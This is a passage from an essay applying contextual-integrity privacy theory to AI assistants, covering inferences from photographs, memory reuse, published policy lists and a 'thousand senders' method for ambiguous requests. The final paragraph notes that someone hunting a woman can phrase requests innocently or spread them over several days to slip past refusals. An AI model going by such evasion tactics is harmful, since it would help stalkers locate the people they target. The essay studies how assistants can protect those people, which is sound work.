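They also object that the theory ignores facts that software infers from other data, such as an age guessed from a photograph. Engelmann and Nissenbaum doubt that software can infer as much as people assume. They use the term conceptual overfitting for forcing a complicated trait to fit data that represent it poorly. A face, for instance, is poor evidence of whether someone would be a good employee. A developer can therefore forbid guesses about character or beliefs because they intrude if they are right and mislead if they are wrong. The argument about accuracy does not apply to inferences that work, such as where a photograph was taken.

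Applying Nissenbaum's reply takes time and knowledge of the setting, but a model has only a few seconds and the contents of the conversation. It cannot tell whether a user asking about a woman is her son or the man she moved away from. A picture of a white corridor with plastic chairs could show a clinic or a tax office. In its 2025 rules on illegal behaviour, OpenAI also told its models never to question users about their intentions in order to decide whether to refuse. Dishonest users can explain themselves as well as honest ones can, though the rule seems harsh on honest users.

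How much the theory helps therefore depends on where the information came from. When an assistant reuses its own memory, it may have observed both settings. It has a record that the woman mentioned the hospital while asking about medicine and that the new text is for her manager, so it can compare the two flows without verifying anything. With an uploaded photograph, it has observed neither the moment the picture was taken nor what the user will do with the answer. The October 2026 rule is well suited to memory, but a model that applied it to the café photograph would mostly be guessing.

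One solution is to do the slow reasoning in advance. The people who write a behaviour policy can decide over months that clinics, places of worship and shelters need extra protection, then give the model that conclusion, much as London's police give officers a list of sensitive places. The policy's writers can also keep their view of what a pharmacy is for after customs change, as the reply to the conservatism objection requires. But, in line with Diamantis's warning, the developer may profit from a permissive view of what a setting is for. Publishing the list would at least let outsiders dispute it.

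Anthropic's 2026 constitution gives Claude a method for cases that no list covers. Since Claude usually cannot verify who is asking, it should imagine a thousand different people sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. If a thousand people upload the café photograph and ask where the café is, perhaps 995 want to go there and five are looking for the woman. Answering helps nearly everyone and gives the five only one place where she once was. If a thousand people ask where the woman in the green coat lives, few have a good reason, and answering the wrong person could lead to her death. Claude can choose a response without identifying the sender, because the wording of the request is evidence of who is likely to have sent it.

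The proportions here are invented, and a model's guesses may be no more accurate. A developer could improve those guesses by studying a sample of real requests, but people who expect a refusal will learn to make their requests sound innocent. The woman's former partner can also spread his questions over several days, so that each looks like it came from the curious majority. An assistant could notice the pattern only by keeping a record of his questions, which would mean keeping one for every user, including the woman when she asks about her medicine.
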